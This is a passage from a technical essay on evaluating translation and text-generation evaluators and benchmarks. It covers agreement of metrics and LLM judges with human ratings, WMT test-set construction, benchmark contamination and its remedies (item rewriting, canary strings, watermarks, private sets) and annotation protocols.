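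- the random error is equally large for good and bad texts;
- the narrower set was chosen by quality, not by the evaluator's own scores;
- the human ratings measure quality without much error.

The last assumption is often false. If human ratings are noisy, the noise makes up a larger share of the differences among strong systems, and the correlation falls further than the formula predicts. The formula is for Pearson's correlation, so it is only a rough guide for rank correlations.

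An auditor can compare the observed fall with the predicted one. A much larger fall suggests that the evaluator has a specific weakness on strong texts, such as missing subtle errors. A fall of the predicted size gives no evidence of such a weakness, but it is still a problem for ranking strong systems. Averaging over more texts reduces random error, but not an evaluator's consistent preference for one system's style.

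### Translations of Galen

*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026) shows how completely agreement can disappear. In the study, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro translated 20 ancient Greek passages by Galen, a second-century physician. Ten came from *On Mixtures*, an expository work with two published English translations, and ten from a pharmacological work that nobody had translated into English.

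Specialists marked the errors in all 60 translations without knowing which model had written them. Each translation's score was 100 minus its penalty points per 100 words, with 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. The *On Mixtures* translations averaged 95.2 (standard deviation 4.8), and the pharmacological ones averaged 79.9 (standard deviation 26.2).

The table compares the observed Pearson correlations with those that the range-restriction formula predicts for *On Mixtures*, using u = 4.8/26.2, or 0.18.

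| Metric | Pharmacological work | *On Mixtures*, predicted | *On Mixtures*, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.85 | 0.28 | −0.10 |
| COMET | 0.62 | 0.14 | −0.07 |
| METEOR | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| chrF++ | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| BLEU | 0.42 | 0.08 | −0.08 |

Most of the fall is therefore expected from the narrower range alone. Thirty translations of each work are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.12 from zero. Only BERTScore did noticeably worse than predicted, and even that shortfall is close to what chance could produce. The prediction is rough because the two works differ in subject and number of reference translations.

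The high correlations on the pharmacological work also depended on outliers. Two passages full of rare names for minerals and plants averaged 33.8, compared with 91.4 for the other eight. Only BERTScore (0.71) and COMET (0.65) still correlated significantly with the specialists' scores under Spearman's correlation, which limits the influence of extreme scores.

Even these two metrics would be unsafe as a filter. The specialists gave one ChatGPT translation 0 out of 100 because of 13 critical errors, but COMET gave it 73.3, only three points below its average for that work. The study didn't test any LLM judges, which might have detected some of these errors.

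### Good translations of the same sentence

Agrawal and colleagues tested whether metrics could rank several translations of the same source text, as a developer must when choosing the best of a model's attempts. They used WMT data in which professional annotators had marked errors under the MQM scheme. An error-free translation scores 0, each minor error subtracts 1 point and each major error subtracts 5. They counted a translation as high-quality if it scored above −5, which rules out any major error.

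The table gives Spearman correlations for English–German translations from 2023, computed separately for each source text and then averaged. The "all translations" column uses random samples of the same size as the high-quality set, so the lower correlations for the high-quality set aren't caused by a smaller sample.

| Metric | All translations | High-quality only |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.27 | 0.14 |
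| BLEU | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| COMET | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| MetricX-23 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.46 | 0.37 |

All the metrics did worse on the high-quality translations, some by much more than others. COMET and GEMBA-MQM, a GPT-4 judge that lists errors, were level in the first column, but GEMBA-MQM did much better on the high-quality translations. Someone who looked only at the first column would have had no reason to prefer it.

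Pooling translations of different sources would have hidden even more. For xCOMET-XL, a smaller version of xCOMET-XXL, the correlation was 0.71 over the pooled translations but only 0.46 within each source. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that this is because most metrics learn to score one translation at a time. *PEAR* (Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post, 2026) instead trains a metric to predict which of two translations of the same source is better and by how much.

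Agrawal and colleagues also tested whether metrics could recognise error-free translations, which made up between 19% and 63% of the WMT datasets they examined. Nine of the 15 metrics never gave such a translation a score of 0.99 or higher out of 1. This is partly due to calibration. A metric that gave every perfect translation 0.85 and every flawed one less would fail this test, but a user could still identify the perfect translations by lowering the threshold.

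GEMBA-MQM had the best balance of missed perfect translations and false alarms. But it often found no errors in GPT-4's translations when people had found some, so its scores may be biased towards the model it was built on. Such a bias matters more when systems are close, because a small unearned advantage can change their ranking. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a translation model from Cohere, makes a similar point about xCOMET. On the 2024 WMT test set, strong systems make so few errors in widely used languages that score differences depend more on which wording xCOMET scores highly than on errors.

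WMT (2026) has made detecting error-free segments a separate task for evaluators. It measures success with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for guessing. As with balanced accuracy, an evaluator can't score well by approving everything, even when nearly all translations are error-free. Participants who submit scores choose their own threshold, which avoids the calibration problem.

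The result also depends on the definition of "error-free". *Pterodactyl* (2026), which presents an evaluator designed for this task, counts a translation as error-free only if it has no marked error and a human score of at least 85 out of 100. An evaluator can therefore lose credit for correctly finding no specific mistake in a translation if the annotator scored it below 85.

### WMT evaluators in 2025 and 2026

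WMT now measures system-level agreement with soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, a statistical test on the human ratings gives a p-value for whether one is better, and the same test on the evaluator's scores gives another. The evaluator's credit for the pair is

1 − |p(human) − p(evaluator)|

and the final figure is the average over all pairs. If the p-values are 0.02 and 0.30, the credit is 0.72, although both favour the same system. Ordinary pairwise accuracy would give 1. The soft version therefore penalises an evaluator for being unsure when people are sure, and the reverse.

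For individual segments, the 2025 measure was the share of translation pairs that the evaluator ranked or tied the same way people did. Most metrics rarely give two translations identical scores, so the organisers used tie calibration, which counts scores within a chosen distance of each other as tied. The 2026 measure was Pairwise Difference Pearson, which correlates differences between evaluator scores with differences between human ratings.

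The 2025 figures below are averages over 14 language pairs, taken from *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 figures are averages over eight pairs, taken from the official results that Tencent's Hunyuan team reprinted in *Hy-MT3* (2026).

| Evaluator | Systems, 2025 | Segments, 2025 | Systems, 2026 | Segments, 2026 |
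|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 | – | – |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.352 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | – | – | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| Sentinel that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 | – | – |
| Sentinel that sees only the source | 0.509 | 0.193 | – | – |

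The sentinels are evaluators deliberately denied necessary information, to show how well an evaluator can score without it. In 2025, GPT-4.1 ranked systems better than any other LLM judge but did slightly worse on segments than a sentinel that was not given the source text. The second sentinel gives every translation of a source the same score, so its score of 0.193 is the share of pairs that people rated as tied. An evaluator that never predicted a tie could have scored at most about 0.81.

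Lavie and colleagues don't fully explain the LLM judges' weak segment-level results. One possible cause is that the judges give many translations the same round score. Tie calibration can turn small differences into ties, but it can't separate translations that already have the same score.

LLM judges did much better on segments in 2026, when they clearly beat chrF, a metric that counts shared runs of characters. The judges are newer, but the measure used to assess them also changed. The new measure is a form of Pearson's correlation, which gives large differences extra weight, so some of the improvement may come from recognising very bad translations.

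The system-level scores for 2026 are high, but chrF, which only counts matching character sequences, also reached 0.890, so many of the comparisons must have been easy. The eight language pairs included Northern Sámi, Icelandic and Estonian, in which systems probably differ a lot. WMT planned to have people rate every system, though it would sample weaker ones less as the rating went on. The 2025 organisers had also chosen around 20 systems per language pair to cover a wide range of quality. A wide range makes sense for testing evaluators in general, but a score of 0.92 on such a pool doesn't show that a judge can rank the best five systems.

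Unusual systems can lower agreement as well as raise it. Some translation systems in the 2025 competition had been tuned to score higher on automatic metrics. On a selection of systems meant to limit this effect, COMET-22's system-level figure rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's barely changed. Removing outliers by human rating alone might miss such systems, because their human ratings may be ordinary.

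*Hy-MT3* also compares evaluators on three translations each of 217 Chinese or English texts. Experts revised and averaged ten annotators' scores to decide which translation in each pair was better. TransRubric, Tencent's own LLM-based evaluator, agreed with the result for 59.9% of pairs. The annotators averaged 54.7%, and the best reached 61.3%, although their own scores had contributed to the standard. Agreement this low suggests that the order of many pairs may be largely a matter of taste. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) likewise reports low agreement on detailed ratings. On some tasks, LLMs agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. An evaluator's agreement with an annotator should therefore be compared with the agreement between two annotators.

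### Win rates against an old baseline

In some benchmarks, an LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and the model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. Once the baseline is far weaker than the good models, they all win nearly every comparison.

Suppose model A beats the baseline 97% of the time and model B beats it 95% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model gives each system a single strength and assumes that the odds of one system beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. A's odds against the baseline are 97/3, or 32.3, and B's are 95/5, or 19. A's odds against B are therefore 32.3/19, or 1.7, so A should win 63% of their direct comparisons, even though their win rates against the baseline differ by only two points.

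Such a small gap is also hard to measure. With 500 prompts and independent errors, the 95% interval for A's implied win rate against B runs from 47% to 77%. Comparing A and B directly on the same number of prompts would narrow the interval to about 59% to 67%. Judge errors make the problem worse near the top of the scale. If the judge reversed 2% of its verdicts at random, A's 97% would become 95%.

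The Bradley–Terry calculation assumes that only the systems' strength determines which one wins. In practice, A might beat the baseline because of better formatting but lose to B on accuracy. The 63% is therefore a reason to compare A and B directly, but it can't replace that comparison.

Strong systems soon scored near the maximum on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions from researchers at Stanford. Its first version used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, as the baseline. GPT-4 won 95.3% of comparisons and GPT-4 Turbo won 97.7%. AlpacaEval 2 made GPT-4 Turbo the baseline, which set that model's score at 50% by definition, and GPT-4's score fell to 23.6%. The first version's results imply that GPT-4 should have won about 32% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo.

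The two GPT-4 scores can't be compared, because the developers also changed the judge and began weighting its verdicts by confidence. A later correction for answer length gave GPT-4 38.1%. Quoting an AlpacaEval score without its version could therefore mislead readers by more than 70 points. The second version of Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark built from difficult user prompts, uses different prompts, judges and a different baseline, so its scores can't be compared with those from the first version either.

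A new baseline separates strong models again, but only for a while, and GPT-4 Turbo is now as obsolete as text-davinci-003 was then. To keep results comparable across a change, the benchmark's developers can run several older models against both baselines with the same judge and prompts. If they change the judge too, they should do that separately, so readers can see how much each change moved the scores.

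### Checks to run on an evaluator

The auditor should first compute the evaluator's agreement with human ratings on the full pool of systems, and again without outliers, which Mathur and colleagues' rule can identify from the human ratings. A separate calculation should leave out systems trained or tuned to score well on the evaluator under test. The auditor should also report results on deliberately extreme material separately, because it would inflate the evaluator's average agreement. For example, Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025) built a test of translation metrics that includes empty outputs and text in the wrong language.

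Next, the auditor restricts the comparison to the top systems, perhaps the best half and then the best five. If the same ratings are used both to choose the top systems and to measure agreement, lucky ratings can distort the result. Choosing the systems by their ratings on half of the documents and computing agreement on the other half reduces this risk. The range-restriction formula can then estimate how large a fall in agreement to expect. The auditor should also put a simple metric such as chrF through the same steps, since a judge that barely beats it on the top systems may not be worth its cost.

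The auditor should report how often people tied two outputs, how often the evaluator did, and how often both tied the same pair. If people tied 60% of the pairs among strong systems, an evaluator that always picks a winner can be right on at most 40% of those pairs. Where tie calibration is needed, the auditor should use separate data to choose how close two scores must be to count as a tie, because choosing this threshold on the test data makes the evaluator look better than it is.

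Every figure also needs a confidence interval. Resampling whole documents shows how much agreement depends on the texts, but not how much it depends on which systems took part. Leaving out one system at a time gives a rough idea of that. Comparisons between two evaluators should use the same resamples. In *Hy-MT3*, TransRubric ranks first in 2026 with a combined score of 0.832, ahead of the same Gemini model with a simpler method at 0.830. Without an interval, readers can't tell whether that difference is real.

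## Replacing and protecting the test material

The owner of a leaked benchmark can replace its inputs on a schedule, have a program rewrite the old items, or keep the next test set private. Before releasing a new test set, the owner can also place marks in it that make a later leak easier to prove.

| Response | What it prevents | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| New inputs on a schedule | Training on the items before the test takes place | New texts, references and often ratings for every edition | Each edition leaks once it is public, and scores from different editions aren't directly comparable |
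| Automatic rewriting | Word-for-word recall of old items | Little money, but people have to check the results | The model still recognises the item, or the new version has a different difficulty or answer |
| Private test set | Collection by web crawlers | Outsiders can't inspect the items or repeat the test | The items reach a company whenever someone tests its model |
| Marks placed before release | Nothing directly, although developers can use some marks to filter their data | Planning before release, and sometimes extra items | Someone removes the marks or copies the items without them |

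### How WMT gathers new texts

WMT prepares a new test set for each edition of its translation competition, and the 2025 edition was the 20th. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe how they built it. They looked for recent texts that were in the public domain or had an open licence, in English, Czech and Japanese. They accepted only texts originally written in the source language, because translated prose has its own style and can distort the results. Each type of text contributed roughly 9,000 words, and professional agencies translated most of them. The main types were:

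- News: articles from February 2025, limited to opinion pieces for English.
- Social media: threads from March and April 2025 on Mastodon, a social network. For Czech, where Mastodon had too little material, the organisers used private messages from people who had agreed to share what they typed into a translation app.
- Fiction: an amateur English story published in April 2025, and two Japanese short stories from an online archive.
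- Speech: clips of 30 to 50 seconds from openly licensed YouTube videos, with automatic transcripts.
- Education: Czech school exercises from an online portal.

These sources aren't equally fresh. The Japanese stories were recent additions to the archive, but they date from 1938 and 1942, so a model could have trained on them long before the competition. The Czech messages had never been public. Kocmi and colleagues give no publication dates for the YouTube clips or the school exercises.

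Using old Japanese stories as source texts does less harm because their Chinese translations were new. In the controlled translation experiments described earlier, leaked sources without their references hardly raised scores.

The test set stays fresh only briefly. In 2026, participants had two weeks, from 18 June to 2 July, to translate the texts, which left little time for the material to enter a model's pretraining data. After the 2025 evaluation, the organisers published the sources, references, submitted translations and human judgements on GitHub. WMT (2026) also advises participants to use earlier test sets while developing their systems. A good score on the 2025 texts is therefore weak evidence of how well a model trained in 2026 translates, even if its developer did nothing wrong.

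### Why the 2025 edition selected harder texts

Modern systems translate much ordinary text with almost no errors, so a random sample would barely distinguish them. Kocmi and colleagues therefore used a program called sentinel-src-25, which predicts from the source text alone how well systems will translate it. They averaged its predictions over each document's paragraphs and kept the documents with the lowest averages. They then read the selection and removed texts that were hard to translate only because they were garbled.

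They used this method only for news, speech and social media, because they had too few candidates for the other types. Fiction, which they hadn't filtered, was the easiest. For English to Chinese, the best system averaged 98.3 out of 100 on fiction, 87.7 on news and 83.7 on speech. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filter, because errors in the automatic transcripts probably made speech harder, and raters who mark errors may give full marks to a story whose style the translation has flattened.

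Across all types of text, even the best system often scored below 90, although at least one system scored above 90 on most segments. The test set could therefore still distinguish between strong systems.

Selecting hard texts has two drawbacks. The scores no longer describe average performance, so a user with ordinary news articles will see fewer errors than the results suggest. The texts are also harder for the people who write the reference translations. In 2025, the human translation was among the top-ranked entries for only six of 15 language pairs, and for English to Serbian it was in the fourth group.

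### What changed in 2026

For the 2026 edition, WMT announced that each text would come with instructions, such as using a formal voice, following a glossary or preserving a file's JSON or HTML structure. A translation that ignores them counts as wrong, even if it is otherwise good. The speech texts are now spoken dialogue, and the social media texts focus on conversations between several people. The organisers also introduced a new way of collecting human ratings.

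Many language pairs no longer have a human reference. This saves money and leaves no official reference to leak, but it rules out BLEU and other metrics that need one. For the remaining pairs, the organisers encouraged translators to edit machine output instead of translating from scratch. The resulting references may resemble the output of the system that produced the draft, which would give that system an advantage on word-overlap metrics.

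The language pairs changed too. WMT planned human evaluation for 16 pairs in 2025, and 11 of them remained on the 2026 list. An average over all pairs would therefore change between the two years even if no system had improved.

### Linking old and new editions

A system can get a worse score in a new edition simply because the texts are harder. *North Small Translate* reports human ratings of one unchanged system on texts from 2024 and 2026. The share of segments with at least one major error rose from 15.8% to 24.0%, averaged over nine target languages. It rose from 14.2% to 34.9% for Spanish, hardly changed for Italian, and fell from 29.9% to 19.3% for Korean. A single correction for the whole test set would therefore be wrong for some languages.

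The ratings came from slightly different groups of annotators in different months, who saw different competing systems each time. Some of the change may therefore come from the annotators rather than the texts.

The same paper shows why the evaluator has to stay the same when the test set changes. On WMT24++, an extension of the 2024 test set to more languages, the metric xCOMET scored Google Translate at 80.8 and North Small Translate at 80.6. On the 2026 test set, GPT-5.6 Sol scored them at 68.2 and 83.6. Without scores from one evaluator on both test sets, readers can't tell how much of the wider gap comes from the harder texts and how much from the change of evaluator.

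A benchmark's owner should therefore run the same systems on the old and new editions, with the same evaluator, prompts and settings, and publish both sets of scores. Suppose four systems get these invented results:

| System | Old edition | New edition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 61 | −9 |
| B | 76 | 68 | −8 |
| C | 82 | 75 | −7 |
| D | 88 | 78 | −10 |

The average difference is −8.5, so a new system that scores 80 on the new edition would probably have scored about 88.5 on the old one. With only four systems in common, the 95% interval for that estimate runs from about 84 to 93, assuming the differences follow a bell curve. That interval is narrow enough to show that the new system beats B, but not that it beats D. If the shared systems rank in a different order on the two editions, the owner shouldn't convert scores.

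Contamination can distort the link. If system D finished training after the old edition became public, its larger drop might come from a leak rather than the harder texts. At least some of the shared systems should therefore predate the old edition. They also need to be models people can still run, which favours open ones, since companies retire their commercial models. WMT requires teams in its track for smaller models to publish their weights, and its organisers planned to add more open models and fewer proprietary ones in 2026.

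### Renewed benchmarks outside translation

LiveBench, introduced in 2024, tests general language models on questions that it renews on a schedule. It bases new, harder questions on recent mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles. The answers must be ones that a program can check. For a task such as summarising a news article, the program checks whether the text follows instructions like a word limit, but not how good the summary is. A LiveBench score is therefore poor evidence of writing quality.

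LiveBench's protection against contamination also depends on the date of the question set. If that date is before the end of the model's training data, a reader should treat the score like one from an ordinary public benchmark.

WMT now also has a shared task for multilingual instructions, which includes summarisation and question answering. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists eight system papers for the 2026 edition. The organisers' paper is subtitled "Small Models Are Not Yet Polyglots". This task is more relevant than LiveBench to someone who scores written output.

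### Rewriting old items with CoreEval

New test material can be expensive. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* (Sun, Wang et al., 2025) reports that the science benchmark GPQA cost more than $120,000 for 448 questions, or about $270 each. Using a program to rewrite existing items costs far less.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoreEval*, go beyond changing the wording and put recent facts into each item. Their method has five steps:

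1. A language model lists the people, places and organisations in the original text.
2. A program looks them up in GDELT, a database of world events, and retrieves only news from after the release of the newest open model under test. A language model summarises the results.
3. The model breaks the original text into statements that link two entities, such as "X leads Y", and replaces them with statements based on the news.
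4. It also rewords the original text without changing its facts. The final version combines this wording with the new facts and should keep the original label, such as "ironic" or "not ironic".
5. The model checks that the new text matches the news and still fits its label. If not, it tries again.

They applied the method to five classification tasks: emotion, irony, an author's stance, whether two sentences are paraphrases, and whether one sentence follows from another. Five researchers checked a sample of 50 items and judged 94% to 97% of the results accurate, depending on the task. The reported average ratings for fluency and coherence, between 2.55 and 2.99, exceed the stated scale of 0 to 2, so they are hard to use.

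To simulate a leak, Zhao and colleagues trained eight open models on the test items with their labels. They calculated the effect in two ways:

- δ₁ = score after training on the test set − score with no task training
- δ₂ = score after training on the training and test sets − score after training on the training set alone

δ₁ includes whatever the model learns about the task itself. δ₂ largely removes this, because both models have already learned the task from the training set. The table gives the average over the eight models and five tasks, in F1 points out of 100.

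| Test items | δ₁ | δ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Reworded, same facts | 11.9 | 2.0 |
| CoreEval, with new facts | 7.3 | 1.0 |

Measured by δ₂, rewording alone removed almost three quarters of the gain. Adding recent facts, which requires searching the news and takes more resources than rewording, removed about half of what was left.

Training the models on the texts without labels hardly changed their scores, and most fell slightly. This further supports withholding the answers when an owner can't protect the whole benchmark.

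Before any simulated leak, scores were lower on the updated items, by 5.4% for commercial models and 3.6% for open ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the commercial models may have been more contaminated. But the updated items may be harder, a possibility they accept for emotion and stance. Also, no model in this comparison was known to be uncontaminated.

CoreEval hasn't been tried on summarisation, which its developers name as future work. If it added new facts to an article, the reference summary would have to change too. Rewriting the articles in SummEval, a meta-evaluation benchmark, would do more damage, because the 1,600 rated summaries would no longer match them and the human ratings would be unusable.

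### Whether rewritten items keep their difficulty and meaning

CoreEval's results are average scores, which can stay the same even when many individual outcomes change. Suppose a model answers the first three of five questions correctly, then answers the last three correctly after the questions are rewritten. Its accuracy is 60% both times, but the outcome has changed for four of the five questions.

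Sun and colleagues therefore compare results question by question. They use two measures:

- fidelity: the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the rewrite;
- resistance: the share of rewritten questions on which the clean model and a contaminated copy get the same result.

They tested 20 ways of rewriting questions from five benchmarks on ten models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. They made contaminated copies of each model by training it on the original questions, either once, mixed with 20,000 ordinary examples (mild), or three times with nothing else (intensive). The table gives some of the MMLU results.

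| Change to the MMLU questions | Fidelity | Resistance, mild leak | Resistance, intensive leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Synonyms | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Six changes combined | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| New question in a similar style | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| New question that asks for analysis | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

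Light edits barely changed the questions and gave almost no protection against contamination. The rewrites that protected best turned the originals into different questions. Sun and colleagues tested methods that try to preserve a question's meaning, and on at least one benchmark each method was not significantly more resistant to contamination than leaving the questions unchanged.

Sun and colleagues give examples of rewrites that went wrong. One question asked for the products of an acid-base reaction. The new version asked how the reaction compares with others of its kind, which is much harder. Another rewrite added "In the United States" to a question about the minimum voting age, which made the original answer wrong. A scoring program that still used that answer would mark a correct response as an error.

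Low fidelity isn't always a fault, because even an excellent new test would have it. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, its results on two unrelated but equally hard sets would match on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of questions by chance. The measure suits rewrites meant to leave a question unchanged, where a low value is a reason for the owner to check the items by hand.

High fidelity can also be misleading. On RepliQA, a set of questions about invented people and places, every method had a fidelity of at least 0.95, probably because a clean model has no information about these inventions and gets both versions of a question wrong. Translation into Chinese scored 0.96 for fidelity and 0.97 for resistance on RepliQA, but on MMLU it gave no more resistance than the unchanged questions.

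CoreEval and the study that found rewording hardly helps measure different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. If training on the leaked test turns ten wrong answers into right ones and ten right answers into wrong ones, the average score stays the same, but resistance falls because twenty answers have changed. Some of those changes may not come from memorization, since any further training alters some of a model's answers. Resistance may therefore understate how well a rewrite works.

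Sun and colleagues also used three detection methods, including Min-K% and a version of the order test, to choose their clean models. A negative result from such tests is weak evidence that a model is clean. RepliQA is the safest of the five benchmarks in this respect because its content is invented.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Large Language Models Under Data Contamination* that there is no agreed way to judge benchmarks that change over time. Until there is one, an owner who rewrites items should at least have people compare a sample with the originals, and should test models that predate the benchmark on both versions. For generated text, the owner can correlate a model's scores on the original and rewritten items instead of counting right and wrong answers.

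### How private test sets leak

A private test set stays off the web, so no crawler can collect it. But anyone who tests a commercial model has to send the inputs to the company that runs it, and the company then has a copy. The company's data policy determines whether it may train on them, as in the survey of ChatGPT use described earlier.

The references can leak in the same way if a commercial model acts as the judge. In 2025, the WMT organisers had GPT-4.1 and Command A score the human translations to check their quality. This kind of check gives the judge both the source text and its reference, the combination that raises scores most if a model later trains on it. It did little harm here because the organisers published the references anyway, but a single check could expose a benchmark meant to stay private for years.

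An owner can reduce the risk by running open models, including the judge, on their own computers. For commercial models, a contract that forbids storing the data is better than the standard terms, although the owner can't easily verify that the company complies.

A benchmark's owner can measure the effect of leaked test items by randomly dividing the private items into two halves and sending only one half to a company's models. The two halves should be about equally hard, so if a later model from that company does clearly better on the half it received, the difference is an estimate of the score inflation. This method doesn't require an uncontaminated model or a replica of the benchmark. However, it works only once per company, because testing the later model exposes the other half too, and small benchmarks will give wide margins of error.

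Scores can also reveal information about hidden references, because a team allowed to submit hundreds of versions can keep the one that scores best and so adapt to the references without seeing them. In 2025, WMT made each team choose a single primary submission and kept the names off the leaderboard while the competition was open. For 2026, it decided not to publish preliminary results from automatic metrics.

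### Canary strings

A canary string is a long random code that the publisher puts in every file of a benchmark. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks from 2022, is a well-known benchmark that uses one. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it, and auditors can test for contamination by asking a model to complete it.

If a model reproduces a whole canary string from its first few characters, it has almost certainly trained on a document that contained the string, since nobody could guess the rest. But people also quote canary strings in papers, code and online discussions, so the result doesn't prove that the model saw any test items. A positive result would be more informative if the file of references had its own string that never appeared elsewhere.

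As with other completion tests, a model that fails this one may still have been trained on the test material. The developer may have removed the line containing the string and kept the rest. Copies often lose the string too, for example when someone pastes a few items into a blog post or converts the dataset to another format.

### Watermarks and marked items

A watermark is a pattern that readers don't notice but a statistical test can find. In one simple kind, the publisher writes two equally good wordings of every input, releases one of each pair at random, and keeps the other secret. A model that hasn't trained on the benchmark should assign a higher probability to the released wording about half the time. With 100 items, it would do so for 62 or more only about 1% of the time, so a result that high is good evidence of a leak.

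This avoids the main weakness of Min-K% and similar scores, because the coin toss rules out style, topic and date as explanations. It still requires access to token probabilities, and it can miss a leak that had only a small effect on the model. The publisher must also never send the secret versions to anyone.

*DyePack* works with models that return only text. The publisher adds some extra items to the test set, each with an unusual trigger phrase and an answer chosen at random from K categories. A clean model has a 1/K chance of giving the chosen kind of answer. If there are B triggers, the probability that a clean model matches at least t of them is

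Σ C(B, i) · (1/K)ⁱ · (1 − 1/K)ᴮ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from t to B

Here C(B, i) is the number of ways to choose i triggers out of B. With six triggers and ten categories, a clean model would match four or more only 0.13% of the time. The publisher can therefore set the risk of a false accusation before testing any model. For written output, the categories must be easy to recognise, such as how the answer begins.

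The extra items have meaningless answers, so they mustn't count towards the score. A developer who studies the file may find and delete them before training. A match shows that the model trained on the released file, or on a copy that still contained the triggers, but not how much this training raised its score.

Marks can also help trace a leak to a person. If the owner gives each partner a slightly different wording of the same private items, the wording of a copy found online will show whose version it was. None of these marks can help SummEval, whose files have been public for years.

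### Encrypted and withheld references

A benchmark's owner can publish the inputs as ordinary text and put the references in an encrypted file, with the password in the instructions. Crawlers then collect the references only as unreadable characters, while researchers can open the file in seconds. Encryption doesn't show whether a model has trained on the references. It prevents accidental leaks but not deliberate ones, and it fails as soon as someone uploads a decrypted copy.

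Withholding the references completely gives stronger protection. If they have never left the owner's computers, a high score can't come from a model having memorised them. This holds only for references written for the benchmark, not for texts already online, such as CNN/DailyMail's bullet points. In a benchmark for testing judges, the owner should withhold the human ratings.

### Secrecy and replication

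Reiter notes that researchers in 2020 usually published their test data, which made replication easier, but that by 2026 some had stopped because of contamination. Readers then have to trust the data's owner, because they can't look for mistakes in the references, try another evaluator or check whether the items favour one system.

*North Small Translate* tests the translation of structured files, such as JSON, on Cohere's internal data, some of it from the same distribution as the model's training data. Cohere discloses this, and its model didn't come first on the test, but outsiders can't measure how much the similarity helped. The paper's main results use the public WMT 2026 test set, which appeared after the model was finished. Outsiders can check that comparison, although the paper discloses that its lead author helps to organise WMT.

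Secrecy is easier to justify if it has an end date. WMT keeps its references secret while the competition is open and publishes them afterwards, so other researchers can check the results. The next edition uses new texts, which someone has to pay for every year. An owner who can't afford this may have to keep a test set private for longer, but could let an independent group rerun the evaluation in the meantime.

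The owner can also publish a cryptographic hash of the private files on the first day. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. When the owner releases the test set, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that these are the original items and references. This prevents the owner from quietly changing the answers after seeing the results, but it can't show that the references were good or that nobody leaked them.

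## Collecting new system outputs and human judgements

To update a meta-evaluation benchmark, its owner has to collect new inputs, run current systems on them, and find someone to rate the outputs. Each human rating applies to one particular output, so the old ratings can't be reused for the new outputs.

Running the systems costs little. Hu and colleagues paid $6 for about 10,000 calls to GPT-4o, which wrote new reference summaries for SummEval's articles. Rating is the main expense. If three experts each spent five minutes on each of 1,600 summaries, the number in SummEval, they would need 400 hours in total. A benchmark's owner can pay people to rate the outputs, have a language model rate them, or avoid ratings by damaging good texts in a controlled way, so that their order of quality is known in advance.

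### Several translations on one screen

In error span annotation (ESA), which WMT has used in recent editions, an annotator reads a source text and one translation, marks each minor or major error, and gives a score from 0 to 100. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) shows annotators several translations of the same document side by side. Annotators score in steps of 5, with a description for each range. For example, a score of 65 to 80 means the translation needs light proofreading, and 45 to 60 means it needs substantial revision.

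When annotators see several translations of the same source together, they spend less time rereading the source, and an error in one translation can alert them to the same error in another. The main test used English–Japanese texts from WMT's 2025 edition. Professional translators rated translations from nine systems and one human translation, with one to four translations on the screen at a time. In the table, disagreement is the average gap between two annotators' scores for the same translation. Stability is the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the system ranking based on part of the ratings and the ranking based on all of them.

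| Translations shown | Seconds per segment | Disagreement (points) | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 0.80 |

With the new protocol, annotators took 31% less time per segment when they saw three translations at once than when they saw one, and they disagreed least with three. In a smaller test with one translation on the screen, the new protocol took 11% longer than ordinary ESA, although annotators agreed more. If the same ratio held in the main test, showing three translations would take about 24% less time than ordinary ESA.

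Annotators also marked fewer errors per segment with three translations on the screen (1.5) than with one (1.9). Seeing the alternatives may have stopped them from marking differences of taste as errors, or they may have missed real errors.

How translations are displayed also affects their scores. Every system scored higher when three translations appeared together, and the human translation rose from fifth place to third. An owner therefore shouldn't mix ratings from different displays. A translation also scored about half a point lower on average when shown beside a stronger one. Randomly choosing which translations appear together spreads this effect across the systems.

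The experiment covered only one language pair and no summaries. The saving could be larger for summarisation, because an article usually takes longer to read than its summary.

### More ratings for close contests

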